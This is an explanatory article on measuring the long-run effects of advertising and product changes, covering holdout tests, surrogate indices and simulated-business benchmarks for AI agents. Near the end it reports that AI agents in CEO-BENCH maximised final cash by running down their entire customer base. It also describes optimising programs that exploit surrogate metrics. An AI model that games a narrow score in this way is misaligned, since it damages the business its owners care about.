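Google acted on this twice. In 2011 it changed the rule that selects and orders its search ads to account for an ad's long-run effect and give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on Google's search ads, describe the effect on both users and the business as positive. These decisions are more than a decade old and don't show how many ads Google runs today, but they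 are a clear example of a company reversing choices that looked better in short tests.

Each study took about three months, so Google had only a few to draw on, and several of those tested similar changes. Critics asked whether the results might only reflect something unusual about cookies that survive for months. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality predicted the learned effects, which would be hard to explain if the effects came from a tracking flaw.

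### LinkedIn's smaller effects

LinkedIn tested a similar design on its feed, the stream of posts that members see when they log in. It normally put ads at least six positions apart, and the test varied this gap from three to nine. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, compared fixed groups, each of about a million members, with some 50 million members who saw a test setting only 0.42 percent of the time. Logins let the company follow people instead of cookies.

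Over three months, members who saw more ads gradually became less likely to click on them, and those who saw fewer became more likely to. This learned change was much smaller than the immediate effect of changing the number of ads. Showing more ads also immediately reduced the total number of likes, comments and other interactions with the feed, which then showed no measurable further change.

Most of the learned effects were still growing when the researchers reported them, so the final figures could be larger. Daily users adapted quickly, while people who hadn't visited in the past month took much longer, and some of them had probably seen the new version only a few times. This is discouraging for the furniture retailer, whose customers may not buy another sofa for years.

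Smaller companies may not have enough users for a re-randomised group. Sadeghi and colleagues propose a cheaper calculation that needs only the two groups of an ordinary test:

learned effect = (B today − B on day 1) − (A today − A on day 1)

This works if the season affects both versions equally. If B's immediate advantage grows in December, as in the search example, the formula wrongly counts the growth as learning. Sadeghi and colleagues think large errors of this kind are rare in practice, and recommend using the method to detect learning and then running the test longer.

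### Permanent holdout groups

A holdout group can also stay in place indefinitely. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5 percent of its users, chosen when they open an account. The group contains roughly 14.5 million people, according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026).

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* to measure how ads affect Facebook's value to users. In 2022 they offered 53,166 people in 13 countries a randomly chosen sum to give up Facebook for a month, and told them that some of the offers would be honoured. The median person wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the study had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of more than $3.18.

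Nine years of advertising had no detectable effect on how much people valued Facebook. People who saw ads did spend 9.4 percent less time on it in the week before the survey, which would matter to a company that sells advertising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may simply lead people to other websites, and they consider time spent a poor measure of how much users benefit.

The survey sampled only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so it would have missed anyone the ads had driven away for good. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the study. The experiment compared normal advertising with almost none, so it can't show what a further increase in advertising would do.

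Other experiments have found little harm from ads, or even a benefit. Goli and colleagues cite one in which a slight reduction in advertising didn't change how much people used a restaurant-search website, and another in which more prominent ads increased use of a search engine. People can scroll past a Facebook ad and may find a restaurant ad useful, but a Pandora ad stops the music. Delayed harm therefore depends on how people experience the ads, and Pandora's factor of three may not apply to other products.

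Permanent holdouts are particularly useful for automated systems because they measure the combined effect of many decisions. A program might make hundreds of small changes that each look harmless in a two-week test but together make the service worse. Comparing users who received the changes with people who received none can reveal this, although it can't identify which changes caused the harm.

### Regional holdouts

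The retailer can't show a television ad to one household and hide it from the neighbours, and it can't maintain a delivery van for only half its customers. To test such activities, it has to assign whole regions. Suppose it sells in 20 regions of similar size, stops television ads in four chosen at random and continues them in the other 16.

With so few regions, ordinary variation is a serious problem. Goli and colleagues point out that regional tests in traditional media often lacked the power to detect effects for this reason. Suppose a region's monthly income typically differs by 3 percent from what its own past and the other regions would predict. The typical error of the comparison is then

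3 · √(1/4 + 1/16)

or about 1.7 percentage points for one month. Averaging three months reduces it to about 1 point if the errors in different months are unrelated. Stopping the ads in ten regions instead of four would lower the monthly error only to 1.3 points, at two and a half times the cost.

In the goodwill example, income in the four regions would be down by 5.7 percent after three months, 10.6 percent after six and 18.4 percent after a year. The retailer could tell fairly soon that television advertising affects income, but would need longer to find out whether it brings in enough to cover its cost.

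The 3 percent is invented, and the real figure could be several times larger. The retailer can find its own figure from last year's records, when it treated every region the same. It should split the regions into two groups at random, measure how far apart the groups drift, and repeat this with many different splits.

The advertiser also has to stop its program from compensating for the missing television ads. If sales weaken where those ads have stopped and the program responds by buying more search ads there, the test no longer measures the effect of television alone. The program's rules and budgets for everything else should be the same in both sets of regions.

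### What goes wrong in long tests

#### People disappear from the data

A long test depends on recognising the same people months later. Someone who deletes a cookie or buys a new phone looks like a new visitor and may be assigned to the other group. If a group loses 10 percent of its cookies each month, 28 percent remain after a year, and these probably belong to people who aren't typical of the group. People who have seen both versions also make the groups look more alike than they should. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that such problems can affect the results more than the change being tested does.

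It is more dangerous to overlook people who leave because of the change. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) simulate a streaming service that puts an ad between videos. They start from 14 days of real click data on 41,768 users, then add an early rise in clicks that wears off and a steady loss of users. In a one-week test, clicks per active user rise by 0.32. A standard estimate of the long-run effect is near zero (0.02). But when the researchers include the users who leave, they find that the ad lowers the total value of a user over time by 0.70.

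An average over active users misses this loss because it excludes people who have left. Keeping everyone in the calculation and recording zero for those who have left fixes this. Pandora's researchers did this with hours listened, and so could see that 40 percent of the loss came from people who had stopped listening.

Simionato and colleagues estimate the lost value by fitting curves to the early data and extending them. Their curves have the same shape as the effects they simulated, so the method should do worse on real users who behave differently.

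#### Groups affect each other

A randomised comparison assumes that what happens to one group doesn't change the behaviour of the other. Television signals cross regional borders, and a customer in a region without ads may hear about the retailer from a relative who has seen one. Both usually make the effect look smaller than it is.

Some effects reach both groups equally, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal them. Hohnhold and colleagues note that an experiment on users can't capture how advertisers respond. If more ads on the page make each one less effective, advertisers may lower their bids for the whole site, which reduces revenue from both groups. The retailer's suppliers could react similarly, for instance by offering better terms to a rival that still advertises nationally.

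#### Seasons change the treatment

The season can change the difference between the groups as well as the level of sales. At Pandora, the gap in advertising was wider in December, when advertisers wanted more slots, than in January. The furniture retailer's television ads might work better in the months when more people move house. A six-month test covering only those months would then overstate the effect for the year. Running the test for a whole number of years avoids this, and a re-randomised group or post-period helps when the retailer can use one.

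#### The effect is too small to see

Pandora needed very large groups to detect the effect of ads on listening. In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9 percent less than the control group, with a typical error of about 0.24 points. With a hundredth as many listeners, or about 18,000 in that group, the error would have been about 2.4 points, and the loss would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

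Running a test for longer adds less precision than one might expect. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, give a formula for the width of the margin of error after T days, relative to its width after one day:

√(1/T + ρ · (T − 1)/T)

Here ρ measures how well a person's behaviour on one day predicts their behaviour on another. Running for 14 days shrinks the margin by 73 percent if ρ is 0, because each day adds new information, and not at all if ρ is 1. At YouTube, 14 days shrank the margin by only 24 percent for the number of daily users, because people who visit every day tend to keep doing so, and by 58 percent for crashes, which are less predictable.

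Li and Yu conclude that doubling the number of users improves precision at least as much as doubling the number of days. But their formula assumes that the effect is the same every day. When an effect builds up slowly, the company needs to run the test for longer as well as include more users to detect it. Data from before the test also help, because the company can use them to adjust for lasting differences between people.

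#### The test costs money

In any experiment, some users get the worse version. Facebook, for example, gives up nearly all its advertising income from 0.5 percent of users. If a change is profitable, a long test delays its benefits for everyone in the control group, and managers will press to end the test early.

In the goodwill example, stopping television ads for a year in four of the 20 regions costs the retailer a net $240,000 in the end. That is a lot for one measurement, but far less than the $1.4 million it loses if the program cuts the ads everywhere for 14 months. If the program is right and television ads don't pay for themselves, the retailer wastes some money by continuing them in the other 16 regions during the test.

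### How long the test should run

A suspected decay rate gives a first estimate of the length. If a stock loses a share δ each month and the effect follows the stock, the share of the eventual effect that has appeared after n months is

1 − (1 − δ)^n

To see a share p of it, the test has to run for ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − δ) months.

| Monthly decay rate | Share of the effect visible after two weeks | Months until half is visible | Months until 90% is visible |
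|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 1 | 3 |
| 20% | 11% | 3 | 10 |
| 10% | 5% | 7 | 22 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 14 | 45 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 69 | 229 |

Pandora's results roughly fit this pattern. If 17 percent of the remaining effect appeared each month, about 31 percent of the total would be visible after two months and 89 percent after a year.

Few companies would wait 45 months, and the retailer doesn't have to, because it can estimate where the effect is heading. If income has fallen by F₁ halfway through the test and by F₂ at the end, and the curve has the shape above, the eventual fall is

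F₁² / (2F₁ − F₂)

Television ads cost the retailer 20 percent of its monthly income before advertising costs, so they are worth running if stopping them would eventually cut that income by more than 20 percent. In the example, the true eventual fall is 40 percent. In a six-month test, income would be down 5.7 percent after three months and 10.6 percent after six, and the formula would estimate an eventual fall of about 41 percent. But if the six-month figure were one percentage point too low, at 9.6 percent, the estimate would be 18 percent, and the retailer would wrongly cut the ads. If it were one point too high, the formula would give no limit to the fall.

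A twelve-month test does much better. The falls would be 10.6 percent and 18.4 percent, which gives an estimate of 40 percent. Even if the first were a percentage point too high and the second a percentage point too low, the estimate would be 23 percent. The retailer would still be right to keep the ads, despite knowing little about the exact decay rate.

This calculation fails if the effect starts late. Budweiser's sales held steady for a year without advertising, so a twelve-month test would have shown no effect, regardless of the formula the analyst used. The retailer should therefore plan for the slowest decay it considers plausible. Before ending the test, it should also check whether the gap between the regions is still widening.

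The test should also have a length set in advance, and neither the program nor anyone else judged on monthly profit should be able to end it early. In the goodwill example, the regions without television ads would be more profitable than the others in all twelve months, so each monthly review would give a reason to stop the test and cut the ads everywhere.

If sales respond as slowly as they did for the US brands that stopped advertising, by about 1 percent a month, half the effect would take almost six years to appear. The retailer can't wait that long, so it would have to measure something that changes sooner, such as awareness, and work out what a fall in awareness means for later sales.

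## Predicting long-run effects from early results

If the furniture retailer uses awareness to predict later sales, awareness is a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a late outcome. Doctors use a surrogate when they judge a cancer treatment by the size of the tumour instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

### How the surrogate index works

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into a single prediction of the late outcome. The method needs two datasets. Older records contain the early measurements and the late outcome, but needn't come from an experiment. A new, short experiment contains the early measurements for both groups, but not the late outcome, which hasn't happened yet.

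Suppose a research firm has surveyed every region for years, so the retailer can compare each year's awareness and showroom visits with its own sales two years later. It fits an equation to these records:

predicted yearly sales per 100 households = $4,000 + $100 · awareness + $50 · visits

Awareness is the percentage of people surveyed who name the retailer, and visits are counted per 100 households. The retailer then stops television ads in randomly chosen regions, measures awareness and visits six months later in the regions with and without ads, and puts each group's results into the equation. The equation's prediction is called the surrogate index.

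| | Awareness | Visits | Predicted sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads continue | 40% | 20 | $9,000 |
| Ads stop | 34% | 19 | $8,350 |

The estimated long-run effect is the difference, a loss of $650 or about 7 percent. In general, if s stands for the early measurements and x for background facts such as local income,

m(s, x) = average late outcome in the older data, given s and x

estimated effect = average of m(s, x) in the treatment group − average of m(s, x) in the control group

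The function m can be a simple equation or a machine learning model. With an equation like the retailer's, multiplying the change in each surrogate by its coefficient and adding the results gives the same answer: −6 · $100 − 1 · $50 = −$650. Without the older data, someone would have to judge how much a point of awareness matters compared with a visit.

### What has to be true

The method needs random assignment, or something close to it, and two conditions that are harder to meet, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means the treatment affects the late outcome only through the measured surrogates, and no unmeasured factor affects both the surrogates and the outcome. Comparability means the relation between the surrogates and the late outcome in the older data still holds for the people in the experiment.

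A single unmeasured causal path can give the prediction the wrong sign. Suppose the retailer tests a campaign of constant "sale ends Sunday" ads. Awareness rises by 2 points and visits by 6, so the index predicts a gain of 2 · $100 + 6 · $50 = $500. But customers also learn never to pay full price, which lowers later sales by $800 whatever happens to awareness and visits. The true effect is $500 − $800, a loss of $300. Measuring the share of orders at full price would help, but only if the older records include it, because otherwise the retailer can't estimate what a change in that share is worth.

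Hidden causes create a different error. In regions where the retailer has had a showroom for decades, more people may know its name and more may buy from it, partly because their parents did. The equation would then overstate how much awareness increases sales. If a point of awareness were really worth $40 instead of $100, stopping the television ads would cost $290, not $650.

Athey and colleagues prove that the conditions can't be tested with the two data sets alone, since neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. They recommend using several surrogates, because together they are more likely to cover the ways a treatment works. They also show that a failure of comparability matters less in some cases, such as when the treatment barely changes the surrogates, because a wrong relation between surrogates and outcome then adds little error.

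### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had followed them for nine years. Over those years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set the late results aside and tried to predict this figure from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and benefit payments. Their older data covered 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored which of them had been in the programme there.

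| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the actual nine-year average effect, while the average effect measured up to then was almost twice as large. The programme's effect faded, and the index allowed for some of this because it reflected how loosely early employment was tied to later employment in the older data. The index was also more precise than the nine-year result, with a standard error about 35 percent smaller.

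The success is less general than it looks. The nine-year average includes the six quarters already observed, so the index had to predict only the other 30. Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough, and an estimate based on the first quarter alone would have been a sixth of the true effect.

Because the late results were available, Athey and colleagues could also test the two conditions. They compared people with the same early record and background, and asked whether being in the programme still made a difference to the nine-year outcome. With one quarter of data, it made a difference of 5.2 points, but with six quarters the difference was only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability did not hold, because people in Riverside worked 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same early record, a gap too large to be chance. The estimate may still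 have been accurate because a gap that is the same for everyone lowers the prediction for both groups equally and cancels out.

Without the surrogacy condition, six quarters of data are consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Without comparability, the range is −7.6 to 19.4. The estimate therefore depends mostly on these assumptions, and someone has to justify them for each new use. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a public library of surrogates that have matched actual long-run results, so that an evaluation of a new job-training scheme, for instance, could use the six-quarter index.

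### Nine trials with long follow-ups

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a broader test on nine randomised trials from Latin America, South Asia and East Africa, with results 5 to 20 years after treatment. The trials included cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. In each trial they hid the late outcome, used the control group to learn how early results relate to late ones, predicted the late outcome for everyone, and compared the estimated treatment effect with the real one. They tried five prediction methods, from a single-surrogate regression to a machine learning algorithm.

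Every method gave estimates that were too low on average, usually by 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations. The average true effect was 0.105, so the estimates were only about half the true size. This happened even though the test favoured the method, because the older data came from the same trial and were about as comparable as they could be.

Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the surrogates probably missed some of the ways the programmes worked. For example, a programme might improve both children's schooling and their social skills, but the trial might record only their schooling. The second is that the predicted outcomes varied much less than the real ones. This explanation is weaker, because any prediction from incomplete information varies less than the outcome, and Athey and colleagues' proof shows that this causes no bias if both conditions hold.

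Where the model predicted individual outcomes accurately, its estimates of the treatment effect were no closer to the truth. For example, household income may be an excellent predictor of who buys a sofa, but television ads don't change anyone's income, so adding it to the equation gives the retailer no information about what the ads do.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That is cautious when deciding whether to fund a helpful programme but dangerous when looking for delayed harm, because an estimate too close to zero makes the harm look small. In the goodwill example, an index that captured only half of the eventual 40 percent fall in income would put the television ads exactly at break-even. The estimate would also seem more certain than it should, since the standard errors of the estimates in the nine trials were on average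 only 52 percent as large as those of the actual long-run results.

### Changes that continue after the experiment

Researchers wanted to know the job-training programme's effects after it ended, but a business usually wants to know the effects of a change that stays in place. The ordinary surrogate index can be badly wrong about the effects of a lasting change, even with perfect surrogates.

In the goodwill example, six months without advertising reduces monthly income by $53,000. The older data come from years when the retailer was always advertising, so they show how sales recover from a dip like this once the ads return. An index based on these data would predict that the shortfall will shrink to about $21,000 over the next 18 months. If the ads stay off, it will grow to $141,600 instead.

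Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) deal with this in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* by predicting in steps. They use the experiment to learn how the surrogates change from one period to the next while the treatment continues. They then use each prediction to make the next, and do the same for the control group. In the retailer's case, six months without ads leave 73.5 percent of its goodwill, and applying that step four times gives the correct figure of 29 percent after two years. The calculation works only if the surrogates capture everything that matters for the next step and each step follows the same rule as the last.

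They tested the method on two experiments in the search function of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Both measured how many days a week a person searched. The first experiment followed about 1.3 million users for seven weeks and added shortcuts to small apps they had recently used. The effect rose quickly for two weeks and then levelled off. Using data from the first two weeks, the method overestimated the week 7 effect by about 5 percent, whereas assuming that the early average would continue greatly underestimated it.

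The second experiment is closer to the retailer's problem. WeChat showed trending topics in the search box to half of 3.6 million users for 20 weeks. The effect fluctuated without an obvious trend for seven weeks, then declined steadily from about week 8. WeChat decided not to launch the feature. Anyone who had stopped the experiment after the usual two weeks, or even six, could have expected the gain to last. The method predicted the decline from the first eight to ten weeks of data, but the decline was beginning by then, so these results don't show that the method would have given an earlier warning.

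Across both experiments, the method reduced bias by an average of 59.8 percent compared with simpler forecasts. It also made the predictions noisier, because errors in one step carry over to the next. In five of the six main comparisons, assuming a constant effect gave a lower mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise. A company that tests many small changes may prefer the steadier constant-effect forecast, but one worried about a slow decline has more to gain from a method that can predict a trend.

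Huang and colleagues also suggest ways to check the assumptions. An analyst can drop surrogates one at a time to see how much the estimate moves, or add an artificial hidden path to the data to see how strong it must be before the estimate fails. The analyst can also test whether the relation is stable by matching users in different weeks who had the same earlier behaviour and the same treatment, and comparing what they did next.

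### What companies do in practice

Companies don't publish most of what they know about surrogates. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The organisers drafted a list of statements beforehand, and participants spent eight hours debating and revising them. The problem they had in mind was using a seven-day test to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect daily users six months later.

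The simplest surrogate that companies use is the early effect on the same measure they care about later, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. The experts call this an autosurrogate and say it is often hard to beat. Some companies build a surrogate index from ordinary user records, as in the retailer's example. Others learn from past experiments how early effects relate to late ones. The experts preferred the last approach because, in ordinary records, people with plenty of free time are active both now and later, which makes early activity look more important than it is. But few companies have enough long experiments to learn from.

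They were also wary of complicated indices. Managers want to know why an index moved, and they stop trusting it if nobody can explain.

To validate a surrogate, companies mainly check whether it leads to the same launch decisions as a long experiment would. Two organisations with indices based on user records said that their indices agreed well with long-run results. Matching decisions is easier than estimating the size of the effect correctly, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that such checks often have too little data to detect a failure. Evidence is especially lacking for harmful changes because teams usually stop a test that is going badly, so the long experiments available for validation mostly cover changes that looked good or harmless early on.

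The experts agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction. The decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix. This result is reassuring about routine product changes, but two months is short compared with the delays in brand advertising. The figure could also be high because most changes had no clear effect at either time.

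The experts named three areas where reversals are more common: content quality, games that charge players aggressively, and some pricing experiments. For a random group of users, Facebook once switched off parts of its ranking that demoted clickbait and similar material. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but had overtaken the comparison group's after three months.

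Participants disagreed about how often the first few days of a test mislead. One platform discards the data from those days, while others thought the novelty of a change rarely alters the decision. They also disagreed about how widely a surrogate applies. Most thought a surrogate learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for ranking experiments, but at least one participant argued that a broad measure of success could cover both. Sigerson and colleagues suggest asking whether two changes work through the same mechanism, which seems a better guide than whether the same team ran them.

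Much of the optimism comes from services that people use every day. The experts list rare purchases, such as travel bookings, among the cases where an autosurrogate does poorly, and people buy sofas even less often. The workshop also didn't cover ways of estimating the combined effect of many changes, which is what an automated program produces.

Their firmest advice was that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate.

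### Learning from many past experiments

A company that has run many long experiments can study how early effects turned into late ones. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, studied this using 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. Their method finds past experiments whose daily effects followed a similar path to those in the first 20 days of a new experiment, and uses them to predict the new experiment's effect on day 55.

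DoorDash's data also gave evidence against the usual assumptions. A treatment's effect on a measure such as orders developed over time in a clearly different way from the measure itself. The relation also varied between experiments. For about 77 percent of roughly 1,000 measures, the 50 past experiments most similar to the new one followed a significantly different pattern from the rest.

To imitate real use, Hartog and colleagues trained the method on the oldest 50 to 140 experiments and predicted the next 50. Its errors were smaller than those of methods that predict each group's outcome and then take the difference. The researchers had only averages for each experiment, so they couldn't compare the method with a surrogate index built from individual customers. The method also can't detect a kind of late harm that no past experiment lasted long enough to show.

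Past experiments can also help a company choose its surrogate. Companies call this fast stand-in a proxy metric, and the slow outcome they care about the north star. They usually pick the proxy whose measured effects have most closely followed the north star's in past experiments. But these effects can move together by chance. If the treatment group happens to contain more keen shoppers, its clicks and its later spending will both be higher, even if the treatment did nothing. Netflix, Google and Booking.com have developed corrections that subtract this shared error.

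Provenzano (2026) finds in *The Noise Is the Signal* that the correction can make the choice of proxy worse. Across 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the online retailer Zalando, the proxies with the most shared error also tended to be the best. Suppose the true link with the north star is 1.0 for proxy A and 0.8 for proxy B, and shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B. The measured links are 2.0 and 1.2, so A leads by 0.8. Subtracting the shared error is correct, but it reduces the lead to 0.2 without reducing the random noise in the measurements. A company would then need 16 times as many experiments to rank A first as reliably as before the correction.

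In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected ranking ordered 82 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 64 percent for the strongest correction. A mild correction that left the shared error in place did best, at 85 percent. The methods ranked similarly on real experiments, but no single difference between them was statistically significant. Only about 10 percent of the variation in the measured effects on Zalando's north-star metric reflected real differences between experiments, so a company with a less noisy metric could reach the opposite conclusion.

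Provenzano recommends three checks when choosing a proxy. The company should calculate how many experiments effectively contribute to the result, because a few with large effects can dominate. For a typical proxy at Zalando, the 262 experiments were equivalent to about ten. The company should also measure the proxy on a random half of each experiment's customers and the north star on the other half, so that the same chance variation can't affect both. Finally, it should score the chosen proxy on experiments that played no part in the choice, again with separate customers. When Zalando used the same customers for both measurements in this scoring, the uncorrected method scored 0.562. With separate customers it scored 0.249, so more than half of the apparent benefit was due to chance.

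Sometimes the north star metric is already available but too noisy to base a decision on alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, calculates how much weight to give the north star and how much to give the proxy. The north star gets more weight as the experiment gets larger, and in an infinitely large experiment the proxy gets none. Chou, who works at Netflix, also concludes that companies with good proxies should run more and smaller experiments. That advice depends on the proxy remaining good, and small experiments make it harder to notice if the proxy has stopped being reliable.

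### When a program maximises the surrogate

A surrogate can be accurate for years and fail soon after a company gives it to a program as a target. In the older data, awareness and visits rose and fell for ordinary reasons. But the program searches for the cheapest way to raise them, which may have nothing to do with selling furniture.

Suppose the retailer's program finds that a weekly prize draw in the showroom brings in 10 extra visits per 100 households, at $20 per visit. The index values a visit at $50, so the draw appears to earn $500 for every $200 spent, and the program moves money into it from television. But the visitors come for the prize and buy nothing. Visits did predict sales in the older data, when people came to look at sofas, but that data contained no visits prompted by a prize draw.

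Athey and colleagues describe the same problem with clickbait. Clicks predict purchases when ads are informative, but a misleading ad brings clicks without interest in the product. Sigerson and colleagues report an example in which a company finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. A program that compares thousands of options and picks those with the highest predicted value will tend to pick options that the prediction overrates, even if it wasn't designed to cheat.

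The retailer therefore has to re-estimate the relation under the new policy, but averaging over all visits can mislead it. There are now 30 visits per 100 households, of which 20 are ordinary ones worth $50 each and 10 are worth nothing. The average visit is worth $33, which is still more than $20, so a program using the updated average would keep paying for worthless visits. The retailer needs the value of the visits that the program adds, which it can measure by running the draw in randomly chosen regions and comparing later sales there with sales in the other regions.

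The same comparison works for the program as a whole. The retailer keeps a holdout group and records, before any results arrive, how large a difference in sales the index predicts between the two groups. When the sales figures come in, it compares the actual difference with the predicted one. If the index predicts a gain of $500 per 100 households and sales don't change, the index no longer predicts the program's effect on sales. The retailer can also compare regions that have the same awareness and visits under both policies. If later sales are lower under the program, the program has changed something that affects sales but that the surrogates don't capture.

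While waiting two years for the first such result, the retailer can use the first month's surrogates to predict sales in month six, then check the prediction when month six arrives. A wrong prediction is a good reason to stop relying on the index, but an accurate one is weaker evidence in its favour, because this check can't detect harm that starts in the second year.

One earlier warning sign is that surrogates that normally move together separate, as when visits rise but requests for delivery quotes don't. The retailer should keep a few such measurements out of the program's target, so that the program doesn't optimise for them directly. Another warning sign is a surrogate moving far outside its past range. If the older data never contained more than 25 visits per 100 households, the index's value for a thirtieth visit is a guess.

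A good result soon goes out of date, because a program that keeps learning also keeps changing its policy. Today's sales figures reflect its policy from two years ago. Sigerson and colleagues list such evolving treatments as an unsolved problem. The retailer can reduce the gap by starting a new comparison with newly drawn groups every few months, and by rechecking the index whenever the program moves a large part of the budget into something it hasn't tried before.

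## Testing the system in a simulated business

If the furniture retailer checks its surrogates against real sales, it waits two years for the first result. In a simulated business, a program can manage three years of advertising in a few hours, and its mistakes lose no real money. During 2026, several research groups built simulations in which AI agents run shops, wholesalers and software companies. Most test many skills at once, but SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler, concentrates on delayed harm. It comes from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), published on 24 November 2026. The retailer could copy much of SMB Bench's design.

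### Two worlds that look the same on day one

If the retailer tests its program only in a simulated business where stopping brand advertising does great harm, a program that never cuts any budget would pass without detecting the harm. The test therefore needs a second simulated business in which the same cut does no harm. The two must look identical on the first day, so that the program can't tell from its starting records whether the cut will do harm.

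The retailer's records fit one such pair, because years of steady advertising spending would produce the same records in both worlds. World A is the goodwill example, in which brand advertising costs $100,000 a month and goodwill provides $200,000 of the $500,000 monthly income. In world B, advertising has no effect, and the retailer would earn the full $500,000 without it.

The table compares the three-year results of three policies with those of keeping the full budget. The figures include any damage that remains at the end, and the third row assumes that the regional trial gives the right answer.

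| Policy | World A: advertising builds goodwill | World B: advertising does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the full budget | $0 | $0 |
| Stop all brand advertising | −$3.6 million | +$3.6 million |
| Stop it in a fifth of regions for a year, then decide | −$240,000 | +$2.64 million |

The first two policies are each ideal in one world and $3.6 million worse than the best choice in the other. Only the regional trial does reasonably well in both, because its results show which world the business is in.

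SMB Bench has six businesses, each in three versions. In the normal version, customers keep ordering as usual when the wholesaler fails to deliver their full order. In the second, they order less in the weeks after a shortfall. The third adds a supplier that becomes unreliable from day 21. The AI agent can see the same information on the first day in all three versions.

### Charging for damage left at the end

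Every test has to stop somewhere, so it has an evaluation window of its own. After a year without advertising, the retailer in world A is $638,600 ahead, and a 12-month test that counted only profit would reward the cut. But goodwill has fallen from $200,000 a month to about $108,000. At a decay rate of 5 percent, each dollar of monthly goodwill would have brought in $20 before it faded away, so the score should be

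score = profit during the test − 20 · (goodwill at the start − goodwill at the end)

The second term is about $1.84 million, which turns the gain into a loss of $1.2 million.

SMB Bench makes two charges of this kind. It writes off stock that customers won't buy before it spoils, and it deducts a reserve if shortfalls have made customers order less. The reserve covers 28 days of lost demand at 30 percent of the price. It discourages an agent from neglecting customers near the end, but it would be far too small for the retailer, because the first month accounts for only a twentieth of the income lost when goodwill is lost.

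*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) scores a simulated software company only by its cash after 500 days. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run ranked second among all the models, even though it had lost its last customer by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8's best run, which ranked third, lost all its customers around the middle of the simulation. Running down the customer base can be a sensible way to maximise final cash, but few owners would want a program to do this to a real company.

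### Reference policies and replay

SMB Bench includes three reference policies to compare scores against. The first is a fixed rule that orders enough to meet expected demand until the next delivery, plus a day and a half of spare stock, whatever happens to customers. The second is a scripted expert that follows wholesalers' usual practices and protects every customer from the start. The third is a solver with access to future events, which gives an upper limit. The retailer's equivalents could be a rule that spends $100,000 every month, its marketing manager's written rules, and a calculation that uses the actual rate at which goodwill fades.

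The meaning of a poor score depends on what information the reference policy has. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, point out that an agent can fall short of a policy with full information either because it lacked some of that information or because it had the information and didn't act on it. Their reference policy gets the same weekly reports as the agent. In world A, the regional trial is a fair reference of this kind because it starts with the retailer's ordinary records. A program that loses $240,000 while finding out whether advertising works has therefore done well.

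Replay shows whether a missed action would have helped. The tester restores the simulation to an earlier day, changes one decision and runs it again with the same later weather, orders and breakdowns, so that luck doesn't explain part of the difference between the two runs. Suppose the program stops advertising in month 1 and writes in month 7 that awareness is falling, but does nothing. The tester restores month 7 and resumes the advertising. In world A, the total loss falls from $3.6 million to $600,000, so acting on the note would have saved $3 million.

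### What happened in SMB Bench

In SMB Bench, an agent buys stock for a fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. The agent starts a new conversation each morning, so its only information about earlier days comes from the business records and its own notebook. It can look up sales and deliveries, compare suppliers' prices and place orders. It can also protect a customer, so that the simulator fills any shortfall by buying locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

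In the versions of the simulation where customers react, three weeks of deliveries that are 10 percent short eventually cause the wholesaler to lose two-thirds of a customer's orders, even though protection looks wasteful on the day. When shelves are empty, sales also don't show what walk-in shoppers wanted, as in the censored demand problem.

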